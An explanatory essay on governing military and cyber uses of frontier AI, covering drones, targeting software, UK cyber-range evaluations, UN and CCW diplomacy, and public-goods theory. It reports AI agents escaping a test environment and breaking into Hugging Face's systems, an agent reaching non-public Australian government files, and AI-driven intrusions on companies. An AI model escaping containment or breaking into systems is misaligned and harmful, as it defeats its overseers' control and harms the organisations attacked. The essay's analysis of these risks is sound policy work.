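# Regional versus global governance of military and cyber uses of frontier AI

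## What is being governed, and by whom

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer drones, to sort intelligence and choose targets, and to attack and defend computer networks. Criminals also use it to attack networks. No single body oversees all of this, and governments disagree about whether the job should fall to the United Nations, regional organisations such as the European Union, small groups of powerful or like-minded states, or the few countries where companies build the best models. They disagree partly because states are, as usual, protective of their sovereignty, and partly because the label "AI" covers technologies as different as drones and attack software.

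Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time and the agents built on them, which are systems that plan steps and use tools with little human help. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. This suits researchers but is awkward for lawyers, who need to know which models a rule covers. In the AI Act of 2024, EU legislators therefore presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

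### Three kinds of use

Weapons in the field are the most visible use, and often the least advanced. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone featured in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (29 October 2026). A pilot steers it by camera and picks a target. Once the onboard computer has locked on, the drone flies the last 500 metres by itself, using a neural network trained on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and aircraft. Its makers value the drone because it is hard to jam.

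An autonomous weapon, strictly defined, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Lupynis doesn't meet this definition because its pilot chooses the target, but some Russian designs apparently do. Kryzhanivska reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones under autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and hit a target with no operator. The analyst Rob Lee, cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, thinks automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

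The head of the Ukrainian firm, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that the software in his drones is very different from the AI that runs in data centres. He is right on the technical point, though he has an interest in making the software sound harmless (he compared the drones to calculators). A small network on a cheap circuit board is not frontier AI, and a rule written only for frontier models would not cover it.

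Command and targeting software is used further back from the fighting. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. It merges sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface, where staff identify targets, weigh responses and follow the results, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported on 22 September that more than 100,000 personnel now use it. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* cites US officials as saying that their forces used Maven to identify and strike over 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. The 2,000 figure is the department's own, and it doesn't show how long any person spent on each target.

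Maven began in 2017 with specialised image recognition. Military networks now also include general-purpose models. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their earlier bans on military use of their models. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) points out that this lets smaller states license a capability they could never afford to build.

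A frontier model can itself carry out most of a cyber operation. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #84* collects several cases from October 2026. On 19 October Reuters reported that a criminal had set AI agents to break into more than 100 companies autonomously. Two days later Microsoft announced that a hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. Public evidence about states is weaker. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells cyber services, wrote in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that suspected Chinese state actors had "reportedly" used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August, but this claim is little more than a lead.

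### How capable the models are at cyber attack

The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. It uses cyber ranges, which it describes as expert-built simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, where a model must carry an attack from first access to a set goal. The newest results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026.

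Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Corporate, management and research staff have separate systems of accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run security software. The model starts with one attacking computer connected to the network, but no login. Its goal is to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research domain's built-in administrator, which would give it control of the domain's Windows systems. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately built route to the goal, and AISI told the models only the objective.

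OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated fault stopped one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

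It is less certain how far this carries over to real networks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the controls that make public versions refuse such work. No human defenders were watching. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it ran badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, so the test measured what an intruder can do once inside a network and gives little evidence about getting in. Other conditions made the test harder for the models. AISI did not give them the best possible tools, a large budget or a human guide, and it regards the results as a minimum.

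Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said these models might already be able to break into some British companies without human help, which he called "perhaps likely", Help Net Security reports. The second judgement matters more for governance, because an attacker who can try many networks at a few hundred dollars each does not need to defeat the best-defended one. The autumn's attacks are consistent with this. According to the NCSC, as cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, they exploited known weaknesses, but the attempts were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

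The older scores are now useful mainly for showing how fast models have improved. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and that spring's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded even that trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May. At that point the best score on a 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended network was six successes in ten attempts.

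These abilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. They trail the frontier by four to six months, according to AISI's figures, and Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

### Four levels of control

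A single state, a few states acting together, a region, or the whole world could govern military and cyber uses of frontier AI. In practice, these levels differ most in whether a body has the legal power to make binding rules or only recommend them, and whether it can inspect and punish.

A national government can make rules, check compliance and punish violations on its own territory. The US Commerce Department, for instance, decides which advanced chips need an export licence, checks where they end up and fines companies that break the rules. Abroad, it can act only where it finds some American link in the goods or the firms.

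A small-group agreement joins states chosen for their power or shared views, regardless of location. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is an established example. On 22 June 2026 the heads of its cyber agencies jointly warned that frontier models could be used in attacks within months, and that assumptions about cyber risk now become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The warning is not binding, so each government must act under its own law. Small groups can also make binding agreements. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and to let each other's inspectors observe.

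The European Union has more power than any other regional institution, so it is not representative of the others. Its regulations bind 27 member states and the companies that sell there. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine the makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Member states can also freeze the assets of people responsible for serious cyber attacks if they agree unanimously. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no comparable powers. It makes decisions by consensus, and its 2024 guide to AI is voluntary.

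At the global level, the United Nations General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, can make recommendations. The Security Council can bind all members and impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The United States and China, where the leading models are built, are both permanent members. A treaty negotiated under the UN can set binding rules and provide for inspection, but only for the states that join it.

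So far the UN has mostly talked. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military context, which invited states and others to give their views. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UN's disarmament research institute, then proposed combining a standing UN dialogue to agree principles, regional bodies to fit practical measures to local conditions, and national legal reviews and training. Even this plan would start with only principles and voluntary norms, and binding instruments would come later, if at all.

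### Why military use often has no rules of its own

Under Article 2(3), the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. According to the Act's preamble, this is because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and because public international law is the more suitable framework where lethal force is at stake.

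The other civilian frameworks have much the same gap. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024. Article 3(4) excludes national defence, an exclusion that dates back to the organisation's 1949 statute. Under Article 3(2), parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities are consistent with international law. At the UN, General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. Non-binding work often has the same limit. The World Internet Conference report acknowledges that military uses of frontier AI are an important part of the subject but does not cover them.

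This is partly due to secrecy, since no defence ministry wants a civilian regulator examining its weapons. Another reason is that states that would never accept limits on their armies may still agree on rules for AI in hospitals and hiring. The UN also has separate forums for arms questions, including the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. As a result, military AI is left to general law and voluntary commitments. International humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, applies to an attack whether or not software helped to plan it, but Persi Paoli and colleagues record that states differ on whether this law is enough. Beyond that law, Mishra and colleagues found in November 2025 no global agreement on military AI, only overlapping non-binding frameworks.

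The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. Some countries use their armed forces for policing, border control and protecting infrastructure, while others reserve them for combat, so an exemption for "military" use covers more activities in some countries than in others. The AI Act's exclusion applies only to uses that are "exclusively" military, so a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public remains subject to the Act even if an army licenses the same model, although the army's own use is excluded.

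The distinction fits cyber operations worst. The same model can find the same flaw for a company's security staff, a criminal gang or a military command, and the victim of an attack may not know whether a gang or a military is behind it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have been AI-enabled. IBTimes UK noted that the government had not named the attackers or their tools. Nobody outside the investigation could say whether the attack was a crime or a state operation, and so which body of rules it falls under.

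### The question

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, argued for worldwide action on 5 December 2026, saying "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (CBS News, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*). That describes attack software better than it describes a Lupynis drone, which someone has to build, ship and fly within range of its target. Maven differs from both because it is an installation that one government owns and can open or close to its allies.

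Governing also involves several functions: setting rules, controlling access (deciding who may obtain a model, a chip or a weapon), checking compliance, and responding to incidents. The UN General Assembly can draft principles for every state, but it does not control access to any model. The US government can restrict models built in the United States, though it cannot legislate for China. The question is therefore which level of governance (national, small-group, regional or global) is better for each function and each capability (field weapons, command and targeting software, or cyber operations). "Better" here means better at reducing harm with the powers a body has or could plausibly acquire.

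## The case for global rules

One argument for global rules is that a country can regulate its own developers strictly and still be attacked by a model trained under looser rules on another continent. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), called advanced AI a threat "that none can contain alone". People who take this view add that a dangerous model has to get out only once, because nobody can recall its weights after copies have spread. One careless developer outside the rules can therefore undo the restraint of all the others. Only a body open to every state could, even in principle, cover every developer.

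Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence for global rules. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. According to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files. Australians had no say over the rules that governed the American company's agents. The Australian case is good evidence that harm crosses borders, but it is much weaker evidence that only a global body could have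 prevented the harm, because the United States could have set such rules by itself.

### Weakest-link, total-effort and best-effort problems

The claim that one outsider can undo everyone's restraint has a precise form in the theory of public goods, which are benefits that people enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer set it out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low, round island where each citizen owns a slice and decides how high a dike to build along its coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the height of the others makes no difference.

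In a weakest-link problem, the protection everyone gets depends on the smallest effort made by any participant. In a total-effort problem it depends on the sum of all efforts, and in a best-effort problem (Hirshleifer's "best shot") on the largest single effort. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied the distinction to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could return from any country that still had it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Cutting greenhouse gases is a total-effort problem, because a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-effort problem, because one capable country could do it alone.

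These differences matter for the choice of institution. A best-effort problem needs no treaty if one rich state cares enough to act. In a total-effort problem, every new member helps, and the usual difficulty is that some states benefit without contributing. A weakest-link problem needs every state to take part, but states that want the protection have good reason to match each other's efforts, and richer ones have good reason to pay for those that lag behind. This worked for smallpox because the last countries to eliminate it lacked money and health workers but had no interest in keeping the disease. Aid will not solve the problem when the weakest link is a state that sees a military advantage in fewer restrictions.

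Military and cyber uses of AI raise all three kinds of problem. Keeping a dangerous model's weights secret is close to a weakest-link problem. Finding a flaw in widely used software and writing the repair is a best-effort problem, because one competent team can do it for the whole world, although each network's owner must then install the repair. Autonomous weapons look more like a total-effort problem, because if half the world's armies gave them up, civilians in those armies' wars would be safer even if the other half did not. The weakest-link argument is therefore strongest for cyber capability, and the case for a global treaty on weapons must rest mostly on other grounds, such as the fear that no army will hold back unless its rivals do.

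### A worked example

Some invented figures illustrate how much depends on the last developer outside the rules. Suppose ten developers around the world hold the same dangerous capability, and each independently has a 10% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that none of them leaks it that year is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 65%. If rules cover six of the developers and work perfectly, the chance of a leak falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If they cover nine, it is 10%.

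Covering six of the ten developers roughly halves the risk, which supports the case for regional and small-group rules. Supporters of global rules can answer that each additional developer covered reduces the risk by more than the one before. Bringing in the first lowers the yearly risk by about four percentage points, and bringing in the last lowers it by ten. The risk left by partial coverage also accumulates over time. A single uncovered developer with a 10% yearly risk has a 65% chance of leaking within ten years, the same as the chance of at least one leak among ten such developers in one year.

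The result changes if the developers' risks are linked, for instance because they all rely on the same flawed software. Suppose a shared weakness appears in one year out of five, each exposed developer has a 50% chance of leaking that year, and no one leaks in other years. Each developer's average risk is still 10% a year. The table compares this case with the first one, and with rules that only halve each covered developer's risk.

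| Yearly chance of at least one leak (illustrative) | None covered | Six covered | Nine covered | All ten covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, perfect rules | 65% | 34% | 10% | 0% |
| Shared weakness, perfect rules | 20% | 19% | 10% | 0% |
| Independent risks, rules that halve the risk | 65% | 52% | 43% | 40% |

If the developers share a weakness, covering six of them does almost nothing to reduce the chance of a leak, because in a bad year one of the other four will probably leak anyway. This is close to Hirshleifer's island. Thieves' behaviour can also link the risks. If spies who can no longer steal from the six covered developers turn to the other four and double each one's risk to 20%, the yearly chance of a leak is 59%, only slightly lower than with no rules.

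The bottom row counts against global rules. A universal rule that halves every developer's risk leaves a 40% chance of a leak, which is worse than a strict rule for six developers and no rule for the rest. To match the strict rule, the universal one would have to cut each developer's risk from 10% to about 4%. This trade-off matters in practice because negotiators often win wider membership by asking less of each member.

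The example also assumes that developers want to keep the capability secret, but some publish their weights on purpose. If one of the ten does, its "leak" probability is 100%, and covering the other nine can only delay the capability's release. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, secrecy rules that leave out the publishers give defenders only a short time to repair their systems. This delay helps, but much less than containment would. A global regime would have to limit publication too, but some who called for global cooperation in 2026 wanted more of it.

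### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024 (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). France, which held the presidency in September 2026, called the first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain. The first speakers were Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, all invited as guests.

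Bengio proposed the most extensive rules, asking governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before deploying it. They would also have to report security incidents through a shared mechanism, using a common definition. He said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Taken literally, that would restrict military programmes as well as commercial ones.

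Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents. His most useful idea for cyber defence was secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about new vulnerabilities and threats, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, notification of serious incidents, and a way for states to verify each other's commitments. These proposals alone would not stop a government from using a model to break into a rival's network.

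Both men's support is notable because such standards would bind their own companies, though they would bind competitors too. Altman seemed aware that his support could look self-interested. He said the rules must not strengthen established firms, according to FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table*.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face drew a different lesson from July's break-in at his firm. He asked for compulsory sharing of the full records of what AI agents do, and for wider use of open-source AI, because he thinks the greatest danger is the gap between those who have powerful AI and those who don't. He told the Council that his firm had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools carried more restrictions. This complicates the weakest-link argument, because rules that keep a capability away from attackers may also keep it away from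 some defenders.

French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot wanted more than shared standards. He urged states to write common rules within the UN framework, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency (尚 and 谭, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that he compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when the world also had to organise a new technology to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. The comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because the nuclear order combined a treaty open to all with separate bargains between Washington and Moscow, and because inspectors could look for reactors and enrichment plants, which are much harder to copy than an AI model file.

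China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for the UN to be the main channel of AI governance and for a global framework with broad consensus to be established soon. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he also asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for joint action against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI. On military uses, he called for prudence, opposed indiscriminate attacks and deliberate attacks on civilians, and said humans must always keep the final decision. He also criticized exclusive technology blocs, calling them a "petty us-versus-them clique" in the translation given by dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

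China's position supports global rules in form but contains few obligations. A framework based on broad consensus would impose little on any large power that might object, and "prudence" in military research is not an enforceable limit. Fu also encouraged open source, which benefits Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, and poorer states that cannot afford the alternatives. But encouraging open source is hard to reconcile with keeping attack capabilities out of circulation.

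Other members disagreed about how much to do and in which forum. The United States rejected global governance outright. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue between governments to rest on consensus. Greece thought the Council should deal with consequences for peace and leave technical rules to other bodies. Britain said in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards", but it planned to pursue AI through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

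Two days before the meeting, Finland and Norway had launched a declaration calling for a global regulator under the UN. More than twenty states signed, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The United States, China, France, Britain and India had not signed when ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported on it. In terms of the worked example, the signatories can cover few of the developers that matter. The four guests came closest to agreeing on incident reporting, under which developers tell others what went wrong but remain free to build what they like.

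Secretary-General António Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November with a fuller version of the global programme. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating their risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, three days after a conference in Geneva had declined to start such negotiations.

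### A vote in New York and a veto in Geneva

Autonomous weapons are the best test of whether states can agree on global military rules, because diplomats have discussed them for more than ten years and most governments say they want a treaty. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, approved draft resolution L.37 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to an allAfrica article by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. Burundi, which had voted against a similar proposal in December 2025, abstained.

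A vote of that size shows broad support, but the resolution could only recommend action. It called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its parties add protocols for particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a proposal by objecting. The resolution passed with five votes against it, but a single objection would have been enough to block it under the CCW's rules.

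The Review Conference, held every five years, met there from 16 to 20 November. A group of government experts had already drawn up "elements for an instrument", and Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted the parties to agree to turn these into a binding protocol within a year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

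Under consensus, a majority facing such opposition can accept a weaker text or go home with none. The objectors need only be willing to leave without an agreement, which is easy for a state that prefers the present situation. The result is usually close to the most that the least willing state will tolerate, as it was here. The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form. The group may propose a binding protocol, but it could also end with a political declaration. The parties will then decide on its recommendation by consensus, so the same states can block it.

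The parties had nevertheless agreed, for the first time, to prepare an instrument on these weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, A News reports. But Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said the parties had missed an opportunity.

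The timetable would be a greater problem for cyber capability than for weapons. At the pace Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete alone would grow more than thirtyfold in those two years, and diplomats would still not have settled whether their text was binding.

There is still a serious case for consensus, because states that own the weapons will join only if they can protect their interests, and a rule they have accepted is worth more than one they ignore. The CCW's parties agreed on such a rule in 1995, when they banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The major military powers accepted that ban partly because they didn't think they needed the weapon, whereas Russia and Ukraine both think they need drones that can keep attacking when jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

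### Negotiating without the objectors

Supporters of a treaty can avoid the veto by negotiating outside the forum where it applies. They have done this twice. In 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban those that target people. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban outside the CCW. Delegates finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under procedures that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines in Korea, and withdrew from the talks when it didn't get them. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

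Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind for years. After the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, Norway gathered willing states, and 107 of them adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

The treaties still did a good deal. Parties to the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop producing them, though the United States had never signed the treaty banning them. A ban on a weapon can therefore work without the great powers. This is what one would expect of a total-effort problem, since a field without mines is safer whatever Russia does with its own mines.

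War has shown the limits of this approach. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined the cluster munitions treaty, have used the weapons heavily since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A state may not stay in a treaty for long if it expects to fight a neighbour that isn't bound by it. The temptation to leave would probably be greater with autonomous drones, which, unlike landmines, have become more useful.

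The General Assembly offers another way around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, and within a week 154 states had voted for it and 3 against. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The Assembly could similarly open talks on autonomous weapons and let a majority approve the resulting treaty, so that states unwilling to join could not block it for the rest.

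The 163 states that voted for the October resolution might not all follow this route. The resolution asked for talks inside the CCW, where its supporters knew the objectors had a veto, and they risked very little by voting for it. Some may prefer a weak process that includes Washington and Moscow to a strong treaty without them. The Geneva mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

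The ICRC has outlined a possible treaty for states willing to go ahead. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to attack people, and it would restrict the rest. States could adopt these rules for their own forces without waiting for others. Hassen argues that African governments should also make suppliers disclose how a weapon selects targets and what tests have shown, and reassess the weapon after software changes. She compares these weapons to cluster munitions, which were made abroad and left lasting harm in Africa. According to UN figures she cites, drones killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026, although nobody has established that those drones chose their own targets. If the main exporters stay outside a treaty, governments that join can refuse to buy such weapons but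 cannot stop a militia or a hostile neighbour from getting them.

The landmine precedent is a much poorer guide for cyber capability. A country makes its own people safer by destroying its mines, but a promise never to leak a frontier model changes nothing if the country has no frontier developer. If the United States and China stay outside, a cyber treaty with 150 members might still organise warnings and help members repair their networks, but it would cover few of the developers whose models make the attacks possible.

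## The case for regional institutions

Most governments plan their defences mainly against their neighbours. Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in 2020 partly with drones from Turkey and Israel, and India and Pakistan sent hundreds of drones at each other in May 2025. An agreement between two such rivals could make them safer even if no other country signed, while a global treaty would do little for them unless both joined. Supporters of regional institutions conclude that neighbours should negotiate now and let other countries follow if they choose to.

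### Why neighbours matter most

The best-known theory behind this view comes from the political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. In *Regions and Powers* (2003), they divided most of the world into regional security complexes, groups of neighbouring states whose security concerns are so linked that nobody can deal with them separately. Their concerns are linked because armies, insurgents and refugees cross short distances more easily than long ones, so a state's most pressing threats usually come from nearby. When a state arms against its neighbours, they feel threatened and arm in turn. Only the great powers can routinely threaten states in other parts of the world.

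Buzan and Wæver also used the term "penetration" for cases where an outside power takes one side in a local rivalry, as the United States did with Pakistan and the Soviet Union did with India. In the more extreme case, "overlay", outside powers dominate a region so thoroughly that its own rivalries no longer shape its security relations, as happened in Europe during the Cold War. Regional rules should therefore work best where outside powers have little at stake or agree to stay out.

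The theory fits the use of most field weapons well, because short-range attack drones are usually launched by a neighbouring army or a faction in a civil war, but it fits their supply less well. *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025) argues that military AI rules need regional dialogues because governments in volatile regions know their own conflicts best. It also notes that external powers have often helped drone warfare spread in the Horn of Africa and the Sahel. Baykar, a Turkish manufacturer, has signed export agreements for its TB2 drone with 35 countries. An African body can forbid its members to buy such drones, but it has no authority over Baykar.

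Distance makes almost no technical difference to a cyber operation, but it still affects who wants to attack whom. In *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities* (2015), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that regional conflicts lay behind many cyber incidents between rival states. Their data predate AI agents and leave out ordinary crime, which follows a different pattern. In 2016 hackers whom US prosecutors linked to North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, although the two countries had no quarrel. AI agents make such attacks cheaper, and no regional group includes everyone who might launch one.

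### The vote of 2 November 2026

Pakistan and Belarus made the regional argument in a draft resolution on conventional arms control at the regional and subregional levels, which the General Assembly's First Committee approved by 180 votes to 2, with no abstentions. The sponsors reasoned much as Buzan and Wæver did. They wrote that most threats to peace since the end of the Cold War had arisen among states in the same region or subregion, so states should pursue arms control mainly there. They wanted a balance of defence capabilities within each region, at the lowest possible level of weapons, and said that states with larger forces had a special responsibility to promote regional arms control agreements.

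India and Israel cast the two votes against the draft, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). India's delegate, Anmol Sher Bedi, said the draft assumed that states' security concerns "politely stop at their regional borders". Bedi called the idea of a regional balance unrealistic. India also saw no need for the UN Disarmament Commission to draft new principles, because the commission had already agreed guidance on the subject in 1993, 1999 and 2017.

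China is the obvious reason for India's position, although Bedi did not name it. India and China dispute a long border, and their soldiers fought there in 2020. A balance confined to South Asia would tie India's forces to Pakistan's without counting China's, which would favour Pakistan. Pakistan proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone for South Asia in 1974, after India's first nuclear test, and India replied then too that nobody could treat the region in isolation. No zone followed, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Buzan and Wæver themselves thought that China's involvement was drawing South and East Asia towards a single "supercomplex".

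India's objection is therefore strong for South Asia, and for any region where a member arms itself against a power outside the group. It is much weaker for Latin America, the Caribbean or southern Africa, where few governments are preparing for war with a neighbouring great power. The 180 votes in favour don't settle the matter, because Pakistan brings a similar text every year and governments can support it without giving up any weapons. The draft also dealt with conventional arms, so it would cover armed drones but not attack software.

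### Bargaining in smaller groups

Regional bodies have fewer members than global ones, which should make agreement easier. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why. In a small group, each member receives a larger share of the benefit from its own effort, and the others notice if it stops contributing. The number of pairs of states also grows much faster than the number of members. The 11 members of ASEAN form 55 pairs, while the 193 members of the UN form 18,528. Real negotiations are simpler because states bargain in blocs, but a diplomat in a group of 11 can know what each of the others wants.

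Neighbours can also trade concessions across subjects. A government that dislikes an arms limit may accept it in return for river water, a border crossing or access to a market, whereas states on different continents have fewer such deals to offer each other. But having few members doesn't help if the decision rule is bad. ASEAN's consensus rule lets any one of its 11 members block a decision, just as the CCW's lets any one of its 128. Small groups also need not be regional, since Olson's argument applies equally to three great powers.

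Chapter VIII of the UN Charter lets regional bodies handle questions of peace and security that suit regional action, and tells their members to try to settle local disputes through these bodies before going to the Security Council. Regional bodies must keep the Council informed and may not take enforcement action without its authorisation. A region can therefore ban a weapon among its own members without outside permission. If a member breaks the ban, the others can suspend it from the organisation, but they would need the Council's approval to use force.

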